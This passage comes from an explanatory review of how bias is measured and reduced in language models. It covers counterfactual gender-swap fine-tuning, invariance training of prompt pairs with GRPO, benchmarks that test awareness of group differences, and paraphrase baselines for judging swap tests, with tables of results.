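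RedditBias compares the probabilities a model assigns to biased comments and to altered versions of them, and a score of zero is ideal. HONEST measures how often a model uses hurtful words to complete sentences about people, so lower scores are better. In HellaSwag, a test of general ability, the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | CrowS-Pairs | BBQ | RedditBias | HONEST | HellaSwag |
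|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | None | 52.5 | 0.012 | −1.42 | 0.158 | 37.5% |
| | Unedited | 51.3 | 0.002 | −1.17 | 0.182 | 37.6% |
| | Simple swap | 56.6 | 0.080 | −1.43 | 0.178 | 37.2% |
| | Checked swap | 53.8 | 0.001 | −1.52 | 0.197 | 37.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | None | 63.8 | 0.112 | −1.24 | 0.208 | 47.7% |
| | Unedited | 64.4 | 0.065 | −0.80 | 0.146 | 44.5% |
| | Simple swap | 61.3 | 0.059 | −1.20 | 0.148 | 44.3% |
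| | Checked swap | 61.6 | 0.050 | −1.08 | 0.159 | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 64.1 | 0.112 | −4.75 | 0.147 | 60.0% |
| | Unedited | 60.3 | 0.016 | −1.16 | 0.124 | 53.6% |
| | Simple swap | 63.1 | 0.056 | −1.41 | 0.117 | 54.0% |
| | Checked swap | 62.5 | 0.077 | −1.55 | 0.121 | 54.6% |

The checked swap improved 9 of the 12 bias scores compared with the original models, but only 4 compared with the models fine-tuned on unedited text. For Llama 3.1 8B, the checked swap moved the RedditBias score from −4.75 to −1.55, but fine-tuning on unedited text moved it further, to −1.16.

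Görge and colleagues therefore recommend always comparing the original model, a model fine-tuned on unedited data and a model fine-tuned on edited data. Only the difference between the two fine-tuned models measures the effect of the edits. Studies of classifiers usually include the model fine-tuned on unedited data by default, because a pre-trained model cannot predict occupations until it is fine-tuned. A generative model can be tested without fine-tuning, so this control is easy to leave out. Parihar and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both used the original model as their reference, so some of the improvement they report may come from fine-tuning itself.

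Llama 3.1 8B lost about six points on HellaSwag after fine-tuning. The loss was slightly larger in the control, which used unedited text, so the fine-tuning itself caused it rather than the swapped sentences.

Many of the differences in results between edited and unedited data are small. With about 260 gender pairs, a CrowS-Pairs score near 60 has a standard error of roughly three points, so a two-point difference is weak evidence. Görge and colleagues also tested an existing version of Small Heap that replaces gendered words with neutral ones, and "he" and "she" with "they", an edit that resembles scrubbing. With Llama 3.1 8B, this version gave worse results than the unedited text on all four bias benchmarks.

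### A clearer effect on the words the models wrote

A simpler test showed a stronger effect. Görge and colleagues had the models complete sentences such as "The nurse is a", with 100 completions for each of ten stereotypically female and ten stereotypically male occupations. They reported imbalance scores, which convert into the percentage of gendered words that were female:

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Female occupations | Male occupations | Difference |
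|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | None | 78% | 36% | 42 points |
| | Unedited | 85% | 29% | 55 points |
| | Simple swap | 98% | 85% | 14 points |
| | Checked swap | 95% | 65% | 30 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B | None | 73% | 25% | 48 points |
| | Unedited | 72% | 19% | 53 points |
| | Simple swap | 88% | 59% | 29 points |
| | Checked swap | 87% | 51% | 36 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 71% | 21% | 50 points |
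| | Unedited | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| | Simple swap | 85% | 64% | 21 points |
| | Checked swap | 74% | 47% | 27 points |

Görge and colleagues describe the result as a success for male occupations and an over-correction for female ones. The last column suggests a slightly kinder reading. The edited text made every model write more female words for every kind of job, but it also narrowed the difference between stereotypically female and male jobs by about a third to three-quarters, compared with unedited text. (Qwen's difference after the simple swap is partly an artefact, since 98% leaves little room to rise.)

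The invented corpus shows why a one-way swap would do this. Replacing "he" with "she" in half of the men's biographies gives 60 female surgeons out of 100 and 95 female nurses out of 100. A model trained to continue "The surgeon said that" would move from 20% "she" to 60%, and for nurses from 90% to 95%. The difference between the jobs would halve from 70 points to 35, but "she" would now be more likely than "he" for both. Adding a swapped copy of every text would instead give 50% for both.

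This test, like others on which augmentation does well, counts the same kind of words that the edits changed. BBQ and CrowS-Pairs also involve beliefs about what women and men are like, and changing a pronoun in a news story may hardly affect those beliefs. Görge and colleagues suggest that the results may also be inconsistent because their fine-tuning set had only 18.7 million tokens, a tiny amount compared with the pre-training data, and because deletion alone may not undo stereotypes learned in pre-training.

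### Training on pairs of prompts

A developer can also use swapped text to compare a model's answers during training. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, did this with pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, such as a request for savings advice from "a white person" or "a black person". They call a model counterfactually invariant if its answers to both prompts have the same advice, tone and assumptions about the reader's abilities, even if the wording differs.

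Training used GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. For each prompt, the model writes 16 responses, and a reward model trained on human preferences scores them. Training then makes the responses that score above the group's average more probable.

The reward model was biased. When Demir and colleagues gave it identical responses and changed only the prompt, it scored the response higher under the male prompt in 74% of cases and under the white prompt in 69%. A constant bonus for men does no harm in GRPO, because it raises all 16 scores equally. But the reward model also gave responses a small bonus under the prompt they had been written for, which rewards the language model for tailoring its answers to the demographic group.

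The main baseline was GRPO on both prompts of every pair, with no comparison between them. This is the closest equivalent to adding swapped copies. In classification, a swapped copy has the same label as the original, so the model learns to give the same answer. An open-ended prompt has no label to copy, so the model can learn a different style of answer for each version.

Demir and colleagues tried four ways of connecting the two prompts:

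- Response Matching penalises differences between the model's next-word probabilities under the two prompts.
- Reward Symmetrization scores each response under both prompts, with its gender or race words swapped to fit, and averages the scores. A response with scores of 10 and 2 still beats one with 5 and 5.
- Reward Expectation Matching penalises a difference between the average scores of the two groups of responses. Scores given under different prompts may not be on the same scale, however.
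- Transformed Reward Expectation Matching solves this by scoring both groups of responses under the same prompt.

The last method adds this penalty to the ordinary reward:

½ × [E r(x, y) − E r(x, τ(y′))]² + ½ × [E r(x′, y′) − E r(x′, τ(y))]²

Here x and x′ are the two prompts, y and y′ are the model's responses to them, r is the reward, E is an average over responses, and τ swaps the words for the two groups. Suppose answers written for women earn an average reward of 7 under the female prompt, and answers written for men earn an average of 9 under the same prompt after "he" is changed to "she". The men received better answers, and the first term penalises the difference of 2. Making the men's answers worse would also reduce the penalty, but it would lower the ordinary reward.

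### Results of invariance training

The dataset had 2,582 pairs, 1,636 for race and 946 for gender, drawn mainly from health questions and general requests to chatbots. Demir and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 prompts that did not mention people, which produced an even-handed but unhelpful model. They then trained it for 1,000 steps on pairs that should receive equivalent answers, and tested it on held-out pairs.

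Ordinary GRPO made the model more helpful and more biased. The resulting model had the largest gap on DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions about people, and the three language models that judged its written answers gave it the lowest scores for even-handedness. All four alternatives reached similar general quality with less bias. The judges gave Transformed Reward Expectation Matching the best scores, but no method fully restored the starting model's even-handedness.

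Multiple-choice tests can be misleading. Response Matching did well on them but much worse in open-ended writing. Asked about the role of a male change management executive, the model described planning, training and risk. Asked about a female executive, it described her as a champion of gender inclusion. BBQ did not reveal the problem either, and even the model trained with ordinary GRPO appeared less biased on that benchmark than the starting model.

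Each judge saw only one answer at a time and had to imagine how the model would have answered the other prompt, which weakens the scores. The three judges also agreed only moderately after correcting for chance, though averaging over many answers reduces the noise.

### When the answers should differ

Swapping assumes that the group does not affect the right answer, which is false for some of what people ask chatbots. Wang and colleagues argue that fairness research too often treats every distinction between groups as unjust. In the United States, the military draft applies to men but not women, and an employer that bans hats may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. They found that a model that ignored group differences could pass 32 of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks.

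To test this, they built eight sets of 2,000 questions. Half of the questions in each set call for treating the groups differently, and half for treating them the same. They measure difference awareness as the share of questions calling for different treatment on which the model picks the correct group, so a model that always answers "both equally" scores zero. They also found that some existing debiasing methods made models worse at recognising real differences. An augmented dataset could do the same if it paired a question about the military draft with a copy that swapped the groups but kept the same answer.

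Demir and colleagues responded by deciding in advance which pairs should receive equivalent answers. A language model labelled each pair under a policy written with domain experts. It marked 1,737 as invariant (such as cooking instructions), 379 as dependent (such as a list of notable female or male film-makers) and 466 as open to either treatment (such as advice before a blind date). In a second experiment, they trained on invariant pairs, dependent pairs and prompts without people, but applied the invariance methods only to the invariant pairs.

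The evidence partly supports this reply. On dependent pairs, the judges' scores fell with ordinary GRPO but stayed close to the starting level with the invariance methods. Models trained with the invariance methods also used information about the group as much as the model trained with ordinary GRPO did. However, Transformed Reward Expectation Matching was less accurate than ordinary GRPO on Wang and colleagues' questions that call for different treatment, so some of the training for sameness seems to have carried over to cases where the same treatment was wrong. The DiscrimEval gap also grew as much as it did with ordinary GRPO.

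The answer key is also partly a matter of opinion. Nearly half of the questions that Demir and colleagues used from this test ask whether society should make a greater effort to increase a group's representation in an occupation. A lower score on these questions may reflect different values rather than ignorance. A developer who sorts the pairs still faces such disagreements, but has to settle them openly before training.

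### How much change would any rewording cause?

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from swapping gender in a prompt and counting changed answers. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compared to What?* that language models also change their answers when someone rewords the question. They gave two models 919 medical exam questions chosen so that the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis. For comparison, they paraphrased one sentence in each question, changing about as many tokens as the gender swap did.

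| Model | Answers changed by gender swap | Answers changed by paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% |

The difference was statistically significant only for the larger model, and even there the effect of gender was closer to 1.4 points than to 7.4. Matching the size of the edit matters because models changed more answers when a paraphrase altered more of the text.

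Yang and colleagues then revisited published findings. In a study of medical triage, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant after comparison with paraphrases, and none of the 5 involved gender. On DiscrimEval, none of 14 contrasts between groups remained significant, although some of the raw differences were large. Demir and colleagues used DiscrimEval without this comparison, so their results on it are less reliable than they appear.

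The method can still find real bias. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B whether subjects in Bias in Bios were professors or nurses. Changing a biography's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "nurse") by about 0.5, which cuts the odds by about 40%. Few answers changed, because the models usually gave one answer a much higher probability than the other. For Qwen3-32B, the gender swap changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did. Counting changed answers alone would have made the bias look negligible.

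This affects how to read earlier swap tests. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that swapping gender markers changed a recurrent network's prediction for 4.6% of biographies, but a raw count like this may include changes that any similar edit would cause. A consistent shift towards one group is harder to explain as noise, so large tests that measured which names a model favoured are more reliable. The audit of a CV-sorting tool used another edit as a baseline, and changing the name moved a score about as much as changing the phone number.

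The same caution applies to measuring a debiasing method. Tokpo and colleagues found that augmentation cut the average change after a gender swap from 5.1 to 0.8 points. If augmentation also made the model less sensitive to paraphrases, some of that improvement would be general stability. Testing the models trained with and without augmentation on paraphrases as well as swaps would show whether this happened.

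A model may still be biased even if its result is no larger than the baseline. Paraphrases can alter the meaning of a medical case, which makes the baseline too high, and the triage study had only 100 cases. Yang and colleagues' most sensitive measures require the model's probabilities for a fixed set of answers, so researchers cannot yet apply them to open-ended writing, where Demir and colleagues found the clearest differences.
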